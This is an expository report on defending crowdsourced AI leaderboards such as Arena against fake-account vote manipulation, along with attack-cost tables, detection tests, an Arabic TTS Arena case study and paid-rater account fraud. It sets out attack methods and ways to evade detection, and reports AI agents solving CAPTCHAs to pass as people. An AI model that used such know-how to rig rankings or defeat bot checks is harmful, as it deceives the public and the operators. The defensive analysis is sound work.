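*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2008) proves that no voting rule can make extra accounts useless and still closely follow what voters want. The proof is short for two candidates, A and B. Suppose A's chance of winning depends on how many votes each candidate has. Once A has one vote, another vote for A must not raise that chance, or a supporter could gain by voting twice. It must not lower the chance either, or a supporter could do better by not voting. Additional votes for A therefore change nothing, and the same holds for B, so the outcome can depend only on whether each candidate has any votes. If the rule also treats A and B alike, each has a 50% chance of winning even when the count is 999 to 1.

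More candidates don't help. Conitzer showed that such a rule can do little more than draw two candidates at random and pick the one every voter prefers. If a single voter disagrees, a coin toss again decides between them.

This assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, worked out what changes when they aren't. Let c be the cost of one false vote divided by what winning is worth to the cheat. An extra vote can now raise a candidate's chance by up to c without making it worthwhile to cheat. With two candidates who both have votes, the best rule gives the leader a chance of

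1/2 + c × (lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1

If winning is worth $1,000 and a false vote costs 10 cents, the leader must be 5,000 votes ahead to be sure of winning. If a false vote costs $10, a lead of 50 is enough. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority's choice wins approaches 100%. But if groups can share the cost of false votes, as employees or fans might, the majority's choice wins much less reliably, however many people vote.

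No major AI ranking uses a rule like this. An operator can accept some risk of cheating and keep a responsive ranking, as long as casting false votes usually costs more than it earns. The price of an account therefore matters as much as the scoring formula.

### What an attack costs

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a simple formula for the total:

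cost = (N / m, rounded up) × price per account + N × price per action + cost of the classifier

N is the number of actions the attack needs, and m is the number the site allows per account. Actions are interactions or votes, depending on which the site limits. In the researchers' setup, the classifier that recognises the target model's answers has a one-time cost of at most $440.

In one simulation, moving the second-placed model to first took about 45,000 interactions. With no limits, a single account is enough and the attack costs about $440. A cap of 50 interactions per account raises the number of accounts needed to 900.

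*Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a study by Cambridge researchers published in Science in December 2025, gives an idea of what those accounts would cost. Many sites text a code to a new user's phone, and the study tracked the market in which sellers receive these codes for their customers. It used a year of prices from four sellers, according to The Jerusalem Post. The average price was 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 12 cents for Amazon, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp, according to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025). Codes cost more on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the phone number.

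These prices cover only the phone check, so they are a lower limit on the cost of a working account. The table uses them for the attack with 45,000 interactions. The price of one cent per CAPTCHA is an assumption.

| Defences | Accounts | Cost of accounts | Cost of actions | Total, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $0 | $0 | $440 |
| Cap of 50, accounts at $0.10 | 900 | $90 | $0 | $530 |
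| Cap of 50, accounts at $1.02 | 900 | $918 | $0 | $1,358 |
| Cap of 50, accounts at $0.10, a CAPTCHA each time | 900 | $90 | $450 | $980 |
| Cap of 50, accounts at $0.10, a new prompt each time | 900 | $90 | $99,000 | $99,530 |

The bettor described earlier, who stood to gain about $1,520 from a small market, would still profit in every row except the last.

The higher total in the last row assumes that the attacker uses an old way of recognising models, which needs a separate classifier for each prompt. The $2.20 per prompt pays for the training data, which is 50 answers from each of 30 models. InterPol works on new prompts, so an attacker using it would pay for training once, and the total would fall back towards $530. Rejecting repeated prompts also discards votes from honest people who ask common questions. The paper's milder option is to give votes on repeated prompts less weight.

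The number of interactions matters as much as the prices. For a new model that appears in one battle in five, the same attack takes about 3,500 interactions and only 70 accounts, which cost $7 at 10 cents each.

### Email and phone logins

Requiring a login stops the simplest attack, in which one script votes thousands of times without an account. It adds little work for honest users, most of whom already have an email address or a phone, but an attacker has to obtain hundreds of them. The operator can keep the burden low by asking for a second proof of identity only when a login looks risky.

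Requiring only an email address adds very little to the price of an account, since one person can have many permanent addresses. Blocking temporary addresses helps only against people who don't bother to get permanent ones. Phone numbers used to be a better limit, but the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes a large market for getting around them. The sellers cover more than 500 platforms and use "SIM farms" to register accounts in bulk. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial".

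An operator could refuse phone numbers from the countries where verification codes are cheapest, but this would also shut out honest voters there, and a ranking meant to cover many languages needs them. Asking for a second code some weeks later may work better, because most honest users will still have their number, while someone who bought a single code may no longer have access to it.

Phone checks also exclude people who share a phone or don't want to give their number to an AI company. The second group may be large on a site where people ask about their health or job.

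### Rate limits

A cap on interactions per account determines how many accounts an attacker has to buy, though it doesn't change the price of each. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* suggests basing the cap on the behaviour of honest users, for example by setting it at the median. The Arena log used in its simulations has 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 each. A cap of three interactions per account would raise the number of accounts needed for the 45,000-interaction attack from 900 to 15,000. At 10 cents each, those accounts would cost $1,500.

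Capping each account's votes at the median for honest users would restrict nearly half of them, including the most active, who supply a large share of the votes. A cap that only one honest user in a hundred reaches would be much easier to justify but also much weaker, because every fake account could vote as much as one of the busiest real users.

Sites usually set limits per hour or per day, and because each account's allowance renews, an attacker with more time needs fewer accounts. With a cap of 50 interactions a day, an attacker who has to finish in one day needs 900 accounts, but one who can spread the attack over 30 days needs only 30. Daily limits therefore work better against a bettor with a deadline than against a developer who wants a lasting advantage. Adding a monthly limit would remove most of this difference.

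Capping each account's votes instead of its interactions would hinder the attack much less. The attack needs only 696 votes, so with a cap of 50 votes per account, the attacker would need 14 accounts.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for software, such as clicking every square that contains a motorcycle. It adds a cost to each action rather than to each account, so even a small one adds up over 45,000 interactions.

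Arena's defences in October 2024 included Cloudflare's bot detection, Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and a daily limit on votes per IP address, but they did not stop the 100 automated votes reported in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. That test was too small to show whether the defences would have stopped thousands.

AI agents can now solve many CAPTCHAs themselves. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three models from 2025 on Google's reCAPTCHA v2 in 75 trials, with about five attempts per trial. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of its trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. The gap between the first two is about one trial. GPT-5 did badly mainly because it thought for so long that the puzzles timed out. All three models almost always failed when an object was spread across several squares. Roundtable sells a competing way to check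 for humans, so it has an interest in showing that CAPTCHAs fail, but later studies suggest the same.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser, where the models had to click and drag for themselves. The table shows the success rates of the four best models.

| Model | Clean page | Page with distractions | Harder puzzles (5 types) | Clicks and drags also checked (8 types) |
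|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |
| Grok-4 | 58% | 49% | 9% | 11% |

The last column is the most encouraging for operators. That test counted a correct answer only if the model reached it through a plausible series of actions, such as a continuous drag. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24% on the same eight types of puzzle. Harder images lowered its score less, from about 98% to 62% on the five types that came in both versions.

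A 45% success rate is still not much of a barrier. If each attempt is independent, a model with that rate will pass at least once in three attempts 83% of the time. *COGNITION* (2025) found that models could already solve picture-recognition puzzles within realistic limits on time and retries, but had trouble clicking objects in order, placing a dot precisely and counting dice. An operator who uses CAPTCHAs should choose the kinds that models find difficult and limit retries.

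That advantage may not last. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, and an attacker can also train one to solve CAPTCHAs. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (2026) tested models on a benchmark built from the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 real websites. A small model that the researchers trained on artificial puzzles did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the large closed models they tested.

CAPTCHAs also turn people away. The United Nations University describes a sign-up form that 48% of visitors completed with a CAPTCHA and 64% completed after the site replaced the CAPTCHA with invisible spam detection. If the CAPTCHA caused the whole difference, it drove away a quarter of the people who would otherwise have signed up. This is only one form, and people who already have an account may be more patient. But a puzzle before every vote would surely annoy unpaid voters, and many puzzles are especially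 hard for people with poor eyesight. It makes more sense to show a puzzle only when an account behaves unusually.

### Networks, devices and documents

A site can limit how many votes it accepts from one IP address, which stops someone from running hundreds of accounts over a single home connection. But many honest people share an address, and an attacker can rent access to other addresses. When several accounts share an address, it is therefore safer to review them more closely than to block the address.

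Checks on the device are harder to get around. A site can recognise a returning browser by its settings, but software can change those. It can also ask for device attestation, in which a chip in the phone signs a message confirming that the request comes from a genuine device. If a site allowed one account per phone, an attacker buying second-hand phones at $50 each would spend $45,000 on 900 accounts. The real cost would be lower because the attacker could reuse the phones elsewhere or sell them. Requiring attestation would exclude people whose devices are too old or don't support it, and these might include many programmers who have changed their computer's software.

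Document checks, in which users photograph a passport and their own face, make each account even more expensive, but they can be fooled. In 2024, the news site 404 Media reported that a website was selling computer-generated pictures of identity documents for $15 each and that one had passed a cryptocurrency exchange's check. At that price, pictures for 900 accounts would cost $13,500. Better checks would catch some of these pictures, but they can't stop an attacker from paying real people to register.

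Identity checks also place a much greater burden on honest voters. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Everyone else has to trust the site or its contractor with their documents. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that attackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users from a company that handled its customer support. Few people would take that risk to compare chatbot answers. Paid raters may be more willing, since they need to receive money anyway.

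### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is meant to do the job of a document check without revealing who anyone is. Systems differ, but the basic method works like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who does not already have a credential.
2. The person's phone creates a secret number. The issuer approves it in a scrambled form, so it never learns the number itself.
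3. When the person joins a voting site, the phone combines the secret with the site's name to produce a pseudonym: pseudonym = H(secret, site name). H is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but is practically impossible to run backwards.
4. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical proof that the pseudonym comes from a secret approved by the issuer, without revealing which one.

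Each person always gets the same pseudonym on a given site, so the site would easily spot a second account. Their pseudonym is different on every other site, so sites can't use it to link the person's activity.

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) argues for a system in which an issuer gives each person only one credential and nobody can trace a person's activity across sites, even if sites and issuers work together. The paper also calls for a choice of issuers, so that no government or company controls who counts as a person. Having several issuers weakens the limit on accounts, because a site that accepts five issuers may let one person hold five accounts, but a small fixed number is still much better than hundreds.

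The largest deployed system of this kind is World ID, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and checks that the person has not registered before. World said it had verified more than 12 million people by mid-2025. That is a small share of the people who use chatbots, so a ranking that required a World ID would lose most of its voters. Other AI companies might also object if voting required an ID from a system that OpenAI's chief executive co-founded.

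Government identity systems could reach more people. European Union law requires member states to offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallets let people prove a single fact, such as their age, without handing over a whole document. A voting site could use the wallets as proof of personhood only if they also limited each person to one pseudonym per site.

Critics of biometric systems worry most about privacy. A person can replace a stolen password but not an iris. Spain's data protection agency ordered Worldcoin to stop scanning people in 2024, and in 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. The cryptography protects people when they use the credential, but they still have to trust the issuer when they get it. These systems can also exclude people who live far from any issuer or have good reasons to avoid registering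 with one.

For a voting site, the biggest weakness of personhood credentials is probably that people can sell or rent them. A credential proves that a person exists, but not that the same person is using it. News reports in 2023 described a black market in World ID accounts at about $30 each. At that price, 900 accounts would cost $27,000, which is too much for a small bet but not for a company that expects a higher rank to attract investors. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) studied Idena, a network that gave one account to each person who passed a live test, and found that organisers had recruited people to pass the test and then taken control of their accounts.

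The privacy protections make it easier to rent credentials. If Arena bans a rented credential, the ban applies only to the owner's pseudonym on Arena, and the owner can keep using the credential everywhere else. Someone who never planned to vote on Arena loses nothing by renting out the right to do so. Stronger penalties would require sites to share information about people, which the design is meant to prevent. Requiring the owner to confirm each session with their face or fingerprint would raise the rental price, since the attacker would need the owner's help every time.

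A personhood check would still be much better than a phone check, because the attacker would have to find and pay 900 people, any of whom might talk. But it wouldn't stop collusion between real people.

### What Arena requires now, and whom a login would turn away

Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) allows one account per person and requires users to be at least 18 or old enough to sign a contract. It bans automated access, so an AI agent that votes on its owner's behalf breaks the rules even if the owner has only one account. It also bans "false, misleading, excessive, or bad-faith votes" and any payment for votes. The ban on "excessive" votes is in some tension with the site's FAQ, which says users can cast as many votes as they like. Terms like these don't stop a determined cheat, but they give Arena clear grounds to close accounts.

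An Arena account is easy to obtain. People can sign up with a Google account or an email address, though temporary addresses don't work (Arena, 2026). Logged-in users get higher usage limits. Visitors need an account to choose specific models or to use the image and video arenas, but Arena does not list ordinary text battles among the features that require one. It is unclear whether votes from logged-out visitors count towards the text ranking.

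Arena (2026) also limits how often people can chat, both overall and with each model, but does not publish the numbers. In August 2026, it was testing a daily allowance of credits. Battles in the text and coding arenas don't use credits (Arena, 2026), so the allowance doesn't restrict the votes behind those rankings. Without knowing the chat limits, an outsider can't calculate how many accounts an attack on Arena would need.

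Requiring everyone to log in would make attacks somewhat more expensive, but it could also change the ranking even if nobody cheats. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* warns that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. They might stop asking about embarrassing or confidential matters, and casual visitors might leave.

Suppose half of the votes come from casual visitors, who prefer model A to model B 56% of the time, and half from regular users, who prefer A only 46% of the time. A wins 51% of the votes overall. If requiring a login drives away half of the casual visitors, the regular users supply two-thirds of the votes. A's share then falls to 49.3% and B ranks first, even though neither group's preferences have changed.

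An operator can test the effect of a compulsory login by first requiring it for a random tenth of visitors for a month and comparing their prompts and votes with everyone else's. If the same models win but the number of votes falls, the login has only made the ranking less precise. If different models win, the operator has to find out whether the login kept out cheats or honest people with different tastes, for example by checking whether the missing votes would have come from a few networks or from many.

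## Detecting coordinated votes and investigating a suspicious surge

Making accounts more expensive reduces the number of fake voters, but an attacker with a budget will still create some, and the operator must then find them in the vote log. Most published tests compare one account's votes with everyone else's, which catches careless cheaters fairly well but often misses careful ones.

### Comparing a voter with earlier voters

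In the original Arena paper, Chiang and colleagues proposed a test that compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. The models have a fixed order, and a vote counts as 1 if the second model wins, 0 if the first wins, and something in between for a tie. Each vote then gets a number:

p = (1 + earlier votes at least as favourable to the second model) / (1 + all earlier votes on the pair)

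If 20 of 100 earlier voters chose the second model, another vote for it gets p = 21/101, or about 0.21. A small p means an unusual vote. Everyone casts one now and then, so the test adds up the evidence over a user's first j votes:

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_j)

If the user votes like earlier users, M should rarely exceed a threshold from the chi-square distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. The test checks M at five random points between the 1st and 100th vote, so a cheater can't prepare for a check by casting normal-looking votes just before it. The operator chooses α, the acceptable chance of flagging an honest user, and divides it equally among the five checks.

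Chiang and colleagues tried this on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" typed 100 times, and on 25 ordinary users with at least 50 votes. The last column is calculated from their results.

| α | Anomalous users flagged | Normal users flagged | Share of flagged users who were anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 93% |
| 0.3 | 21 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 72% |

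The paper gives a true positive rate of 90%, but this seems to be the share of flagged users who were anomalous. At α = 0.1, the test caught only 52% of the anomalous users. Those it missed behaved oddly only some of the time. There were so few normal users that one false alarm is consistent with a false alarm rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%. The anomalous users were careless rather than organised cheats, so the results are weak evidence of how well the test would catch forty accounts that all back the same model.

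The formula needs a few changes before reuse. A vote for the first model always gets p = 1, because every earlier vote was at least as favourable to the second. An account that promotes a model listed first would therefore never look unusual, unless the operator also runs the test with the order reversed. The test also skips most small accounts. An account with eight votes has only about a 35% chance of reaching any of the five checks. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, uses the same test but picks the five points from the votes a user has cast. Even then, an account with three votes would be flagged only if each vote was a choice that only about 8% of earlier voters had made.

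The chi-square threshold is also too high for votes, because they have only a few possible outcomes. At α = 0.1, M must reach 60.4 after 20 votes. Someone who made 20 choices that each matched only a quarter of earlier voters would score about 54 and would not be flagged, although an honest voter would do this less than once in a trillion times. A threshold this high should flag almost no honest people, so the eight false alarms at α = 0.3 are puzzling. The code may have differed from the published formula, or heavy users may have strong personal tastes.

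The earlier votes also have to be recent. Chen and colleagues saw voters grow harsher, and at that rate ordinary voters would choose "both are bad" about 20 percentage points more often than in a year-old baseline.

### Simulating honest voters

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* replaces the chi-square threshold with a simulation. In its simplest form, the test works like this:

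1. For each of an account's votes, find the probability that an honest voter would make the same choice, based on past votes.
2. Multiply these probabilities to get L, the likelihood of the whole record, and calculate T = −2 ln L. Unusual records have a high T.
3. Simulate many honest voters using the same probabilities and calculate T for each.
4. The p-value is the share of simulated voters whose T is at least as high as the account's. Flag the account if this is below 0.01.

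Suppose an account votes in ten battles, and honest voters choose the favourite 70% of the time in each. About 1.06% of simulated honest voters would pick the underdog at least seven times, and 0.16% at least eight times. The test therefore flags an account that picks the underdog eight or more times. A cheat who clicks at random has about a 5% chance of being flagged after ten votes, 66% after 50 and 96% after 100. The test needs far more votes when the models are closely matched. If honest voters choose the favourite only 55% of the time, catching 80% of random clickers takes about 1,000 votes from each.

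In the paper's experiments, the attacker always voted for the target model. The test could detect this attacker if it chose at random in the other battles, but the attacker easily avoided detection by using the public ranking to make those choices. The target appears in only about one battle in 65, so an account with 100 votes would have one or two false votes among about 98 that look ordinary. The test also flags only disagreement with the ranking. An account that picked the higher-ranked model every time would get the lowest possible T, even though real people are much less consistent. When Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge 160 battles carefully, with fact-checking, two students agreed only 79% to 90% of the time. An operator should therefore also look for accounts that agree with the ranking too consistently.

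### Publishing a slightly wrong ranking

To catch attackers who copy the public ranking, the same paper suggests adding random noise to the scores before publishing them. The operator keeps the true scores and calculates

Λ = (probability of the account's votes under the published scores) / (probability under the true scores)

An honest voter has no reason to follow the errors, so a high Λ suggests that the account is copying the published ranking. For a given rate of false alarms, no other test of these two explanations catches more copiers. (The paper multiplies a model's chances against every rival to get the probability of a vote for it. Using its chance against the opponent it actually faced is simpler and makes more sense.)

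In the experiments, more noise made copiers easier to detect but moved models further from their true ranks. This trade-off looks poor near the top of the leaderboard. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points and the attacker votes for each model as often as its published score predicts. Catching 80% of such accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine ones would take about 1,500 votes per account between evenly matched models, and two models three points apart would appear in the wrong order about 46% of the time. With a standard deviation of 100 points, detection would take only around 60 votes per account, but the order of the leading models would be close to random.

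The operator also has to decide whether everyone sees the same noisy scores. If they do, the public gets a wrong ranking, and some bets pay out on it. If each user sees different noise, an attacker with 100 accounts can average their scores and remove 90% of it. Publishing the votes would defeat the method, because anyone could recalculate the true scores. These drawbacks seem too serious for a ranking that people use to choose between leading models.

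### Suspending accounts that repeat the same choice

Min and colleagues tested a simpler rule against an attacker who abstains unless the target model appears. If an account makes the same choice, including abstaining, in too many battles in a row, the site discards its next 200 votes. Even when the rule allowed up to 100 identical choices in a row, it removed 80% of the attacker's gain in rank.

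The rule works because about one in five gaps between the target's appearances lasts at least 100 battles. It also does little harm to honest people who use the site as a free chatbot and never vote, since they have no votes to lose. But an attacker who knows the limit can switch accounts after 99 interactions. The attack described earlier, with 45,000 interactions, would then take 455 accounts. An attacker can also vote at random in the other battles.

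Min and colleagues then used the likelihood test. It detected random voting and their stronger attack, which uses past votes to choose the vote that most helps the attacker in every battle. When the attacker replaced about 20% of those votes with ordinary ones, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the gain in rank fell by less than 15%. Their other attack, which needs only the public scores, was hard to detect even without disguise. They warned that using several accounts weakens any test of individual users, so they tried filtering out unlikely votes instead.

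Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose votes always help one model. Honest votes on unrelated models should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. The influence formula from the audit of close rankings can turn this into a test. For each vote, let e be the effect of a win by the first model in the battle on the target's lead over its nearest rival, compared with a loss. Using y for the result and p for the first model's predicted chance of winning, as before, the operator adds up

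S = sum of (y − p) × e

For honest votes, S averages zero, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)e². An S more than three standard deviations above zero would be suspicious for one account and one model chosen in advance, but not if the operator had searched every combination, because with 300 models and 100,000 accounts, chance alone would produce about 40,000 such results. The operator should therefore start with the model whose rank has just jumped.

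### How many flagged accounts would be fake

Even an accurate test can flag more honest people than cheats when cheats are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a site has 100,000 honest voters and 900 fake accounts, and its test has a 1% false-alarm rate and catches 80% of fakes:

| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Fake | 900 | 720 | 180 |

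Only 42% of the 1,720 flagged accounts are fake. If there were 90 fake accounts instead of 900, the share would be 7%. With 900 fake accounts and the rates that Chiang and colleagues measured at α = 0.1, the test would flag 4,000 honest voters and 468 fake accounts, so about 10% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

The test in the example is still useful. If each fake account casts the same number of votes, removing 720 of the 900 leaves the attacker with a fifth of the false votes, so the attacker needs about five times as many accounts to have the same effect. The test also deletes the votes of 1,000 honest people. They are only a small share of the site's 100,000 voters, but the test picks people with unusual tastes, so deleting their votes moves the ranking towards the majority's opinion.

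A second check can separate most of the fakes from the honest voters. Suppose 80% of the flagged fakes share a device with other flagged accounts, but only 5% of the flagged honest voters do. Keeping only the accounts that share a device leaves 576 fakes and 50 honest voters, so 92% of the remaining accounts are fake. This only works if the second check uses different evidence, because another test of unusual votes would mostly flag the same honest people.

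### Looking for links between accounts

Coordinated accounts can each look normal while their combined votes show a pattern. Suppose 100 accounts each vote once in a battle that includes the target model, and all 100 choose it. If the model normally wins half of its battles, a single vote for it is unremarkable, but 100 out of 100 is practically impossible by chance.

The operator has to group the accounts by something other than their votes, though, because accounts selected for voting for a model will agree on it whether or not they are coordinated. A safer method is to group accounts by timing, devices or prompts, test each group's votes together, and compare the results with those of random groups of the same size.

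**Timing** is the easiest of these to misread. Chiang and colleagues saw honest votes spike whenever Arena added models or updated the ranking. On a large site, it is also common for pairs of accounts to vote at nearly the same time by coincidence. If 100,000 accounts each voted eight times at random moments in a month, about 22 pairs would vote within a minute of each other three times. The real number would be higher, because people vote at similar times of day. A group of 30 accounts that repeatedly vote in the same order is much harder to explain as coincidence.

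Shared devices are stronger evidence than shared IP addresses, although a family or a school computer room can share a device too.

**Similar prompts** can link accounts that share nothing else. When Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's prompts into 600 topics, the largest topic made up only 1% of prompts. If a fifth of the prompts in a surge concern one narrow topic, the voters probably have something in common, such as a script, a class assignment or a forum post. AI agents can easily vary their prompts, so a lack of similarity doesn't rule out coordination. Similar prompts don't prove that votes are fake, since people can choose prompts strategically and still vote sincerely.

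Another useful signal is the ratio of prompts to votes, which is high for an attacker who waits for one model to appear before voting. The operator can still see this when it combines the records of linked accounts. Fleisig and colleagues recommend preventing people from viewing many comparisons without voting. An attacker would then have to vote in more battles and leave more evidence.

### The surge on the Arabic TTS Arena

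Researchers found that two votes could decide first place on Arena, and they advised operators to screen for outliers, The Decoder reported. Operators should investigate outliers before deleting them, as the example of a smaller ranking shows.

The Arabic TTS Arena ranks Arabic text-to-speech models. Navid, a company in Riyadh, runs it, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi AI firm launches community-driven Arabic TTS leaderboard*. Listeners compare two voices without knowing which models produced them. The site's public code, Navid's *Arabic TTS Arena*, requires only 45 of these comparisons before a model appears in the ranking, so one busy day can have a large effect.

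Rashad's *On the integrity of the Arabic TTS Arena leaderboard* describes an audit that began when users complained that some voices' high rankings didn't match what they heard. Their doubts centred on July 23, when votes surged and the model Audar-TTS-V1-Pro won 91 of 92 battles. A proposed filter would have dropped Audar from second place to fifteenth.

The reviewers then used a classifier to sort all the site's prompts by dialect. Nearly two-thirds of the votes were on prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and books, where a model called AIC TTS led. Other models led in Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine and Maghrebi Arabic. Audar did especially well on Saudi and Gulf prompts. The reviewers concluded that the surge was legitimate and kept all 6,622 votes. They added a separate ranking for each dialect and more test sentences from different regions. They also warned that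 some of the dialect rankings were still based on little data.

Dialect alone could plausibly explain 91 wins out of 92 only if Audar normally won roughly 95% of its battles on such prompts, which corresponds to a lead of about 500 points over its opponents. At that rate, the chance of doing at least this well would be about one in 20, compared with about one in 1,400 at 90% and one in four trillion at 70%. Such a lead is possible if most rivals pronounce Gulf Arabic badly. But Rashad says Audar's Gulf result is uncertain once the day of the surge is left out, and the other days are the best independent check.

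The calculation also assumes 92 separate judgements. One listener who loved Audar's voice could produce the same result honestly by voting all afternoon, and so could friends of the developer who deliberately typed Gulf Arabic prompts. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs to know how many people voted and how they behaved in other battles. If 15 models are shown equally often, Audar appears in two of every 15 battles, so 92 battles with Audar imply about 690 in total. If the same people cast few votes in the other 600 or so, they were probably skipping battles until Audar appeared. If they did vote in those battles, their choices should favour whichever of the other models speaks Gulf Arabic best.

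Keeping the votes was reasonable, because the operator can still remove them later and the dialect rankings limit their effect in the meantime. The dialect evidence alone isn't enough to call them legitimate. The filter would have been a mistake, because it would have penalized a model for being good at something most voters didn't ask for.

Another voice ranking with a similar name has stricter rules that would make such a surge easier to judge. TTS Arena's *Voting* says voters need a Hugging Face account at least 30 days old and must listen to enough of each clip before voting. Only votes on unchanged sentences from the site's own pool affect the public ratings. This stops people from raising a model's rating with prompts that suit it, but the ratings then cover only the kinds of sentences in the pool. On the Arabic site, a pool of formal sentences would have hidden the differences between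 dialects.

### Steps in a fair investigation

1. Save the complete log before changing anything, and mark the affected rank as under review. If a bet is about to settle on it, say so publicly.
2. Write down the rule for removing votes before looking at which models it would hurt. Then apply it to every model and every day. If it also removes votes from quiet days that nobody doubts, it is probably too broad.
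3. Look for an ordinary cause, such as a new release, a news story or a post in a forum. Ask the model's developer, who may know about a promotion.
4. Split the votes by language, subject and type of prompt, and compare each group with the same group on other days. Without this step, the Arabic reviewers would have had no explanation except cheating.
5. Count the people behind the votes and check for shared devices, matching times and skipped battles. Use random groups of honest accounts for comparison.
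6. Have new judges repeat a sample of the battles without seeing the models' names or the original votes. Chiang and colleagues found that Arena's ordinary voters agreed with careful graduate students 73% to 83% of the time. In a surge of 92 votes, agreement of 78% would mean about 72 matches. If the winning model were really no better than its rivals, there would be about 46. The judges must know the language or subject, and the site needs to have saved the original answers.
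7. Choose the mildest remedy that fits the evidence. An operator who is unsure can give the votes less weight, limit how much one person contributes or show the model as tied with its neighbours. Deletion makes sense when several independent kinds of evidence agree.
8. Publish the ranking with and without the disputed votes, explain the decision, and let the people affected appeal. Keep the deleted votes in case the decision turns out to be wrong.

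The sixth step is underused. The graduate students took three to five minutes to judge each battle, so one person could repeat all 92 in a day. Repeating them shows whether the winning answers were better, which matters most for the ranking, though it can't prove that the votes came from separate people.

### Publishing votes for outside audits

Outsiders can only check a decision like this if they can see the votes. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* describes sharing preference data and one million user prompts with researchers. Much of the research on Arena's weaknesses, including the simulations by Min and colleagues and by Fleisig and colleagues, depends on its public votes. Partial disclosure tends to cause disputes without resolving them. When Singh and colleagues put the open-weight models' share of Arena's data at 29.7%, Arena replied that its own statistics showed 40.9% and that the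 estimate had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. Either side could have settled the dispute by counting entries in a complete log.

Attackers can use the same data. They can use past votes to rehearse an attack, identify the most useful votes and learn what normal voting looks like. They can use published answers to train classifiers that recognise models. Hiding the votes would slow attackers down but not stop them, because one of the attacks by Min and colleagues needs only the public scores. Attackers can also disguise an account using only the public ranking.

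Voters' privacy is a stronger reason for caution. People paste letters, medical questions and code into their prompts, and a permanent identifier would link everything one person asked. Most audits need only the two models, the choice, the approximate time, the language and subject, and a code that links the votes from one account, so the prompts can be left out. Arena's public log lacks such a code because its identifiers are based on IP addresses.

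Publishing votes after a delay, such as three months, would also help. Researchers could still find problems with the scoring method, but attackers couldn't see the votes on the newest models, where each false vote has the most effect. The data would come too late for someone whose bet had already settled on a false ranking, so the operator could also give one independent auditor immediate access to all the site's data, including device records.

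The operator should publish what kinds of voting it forbids and how people can appeal, but keep the exact thresholds private. If an attacker knows that the limit is 100 repeated choices, they can stop at 99. The auditor can check that the operator applies the same thresholds to every model, and the operator can publish how many votes it removed for and against each one.

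## Checking that paid raters are distinct people doing their own work

A company that pays its raters can check them much more closely than a voting site can check its visitors, because it can ask for a passport, a tax number and a bank account. But payment also attracts people who would never bother to rig a ranking. They want to finish as many tasks on as many accounts as they can, and they damage the data as a side effect.

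### From the laboratory to the person at the keyboard

AI laboratories buy much of their human feedback from data vendors, which hire contractors online. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling, and says that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. A laboratory may know its raters only by account number, so it depends on the vendor to make sure that each account belongs to a different person.

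AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how people join Outlier, a platform owned by the data vendor Scale AI. Applicants give a name, address and phone number, confirm the number, provide identity and tax documents, and set up payment, usually through PayPal. The account is then "ready to task". Outlier hires worldwide and pays the customary rate in each country, so the same work earns far more on a Canadian account than on an Indian one.

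That difference in pay creates a market for accounts. Someone in a rich country can pass the checks and then sell or rent out the account. The worker who takes it over uses a residential proxy, which routes traffic through a home connection in the right country, to hide their location. When one person or team runs several such accounts, this is a Sybil attack. People with a single genuine account can also cheat by clicking at random or pasting the task into a chatbot.

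### The trade in accounts

AlgorithmWatch's reporters went undercover in the Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade these accounts. One reporter posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome. A man with a Kenyan phone number began opening an Outlier account in Bartolome's name through a Spanish proxy, and said he prepared ten false accounts a day for work. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of an ID.

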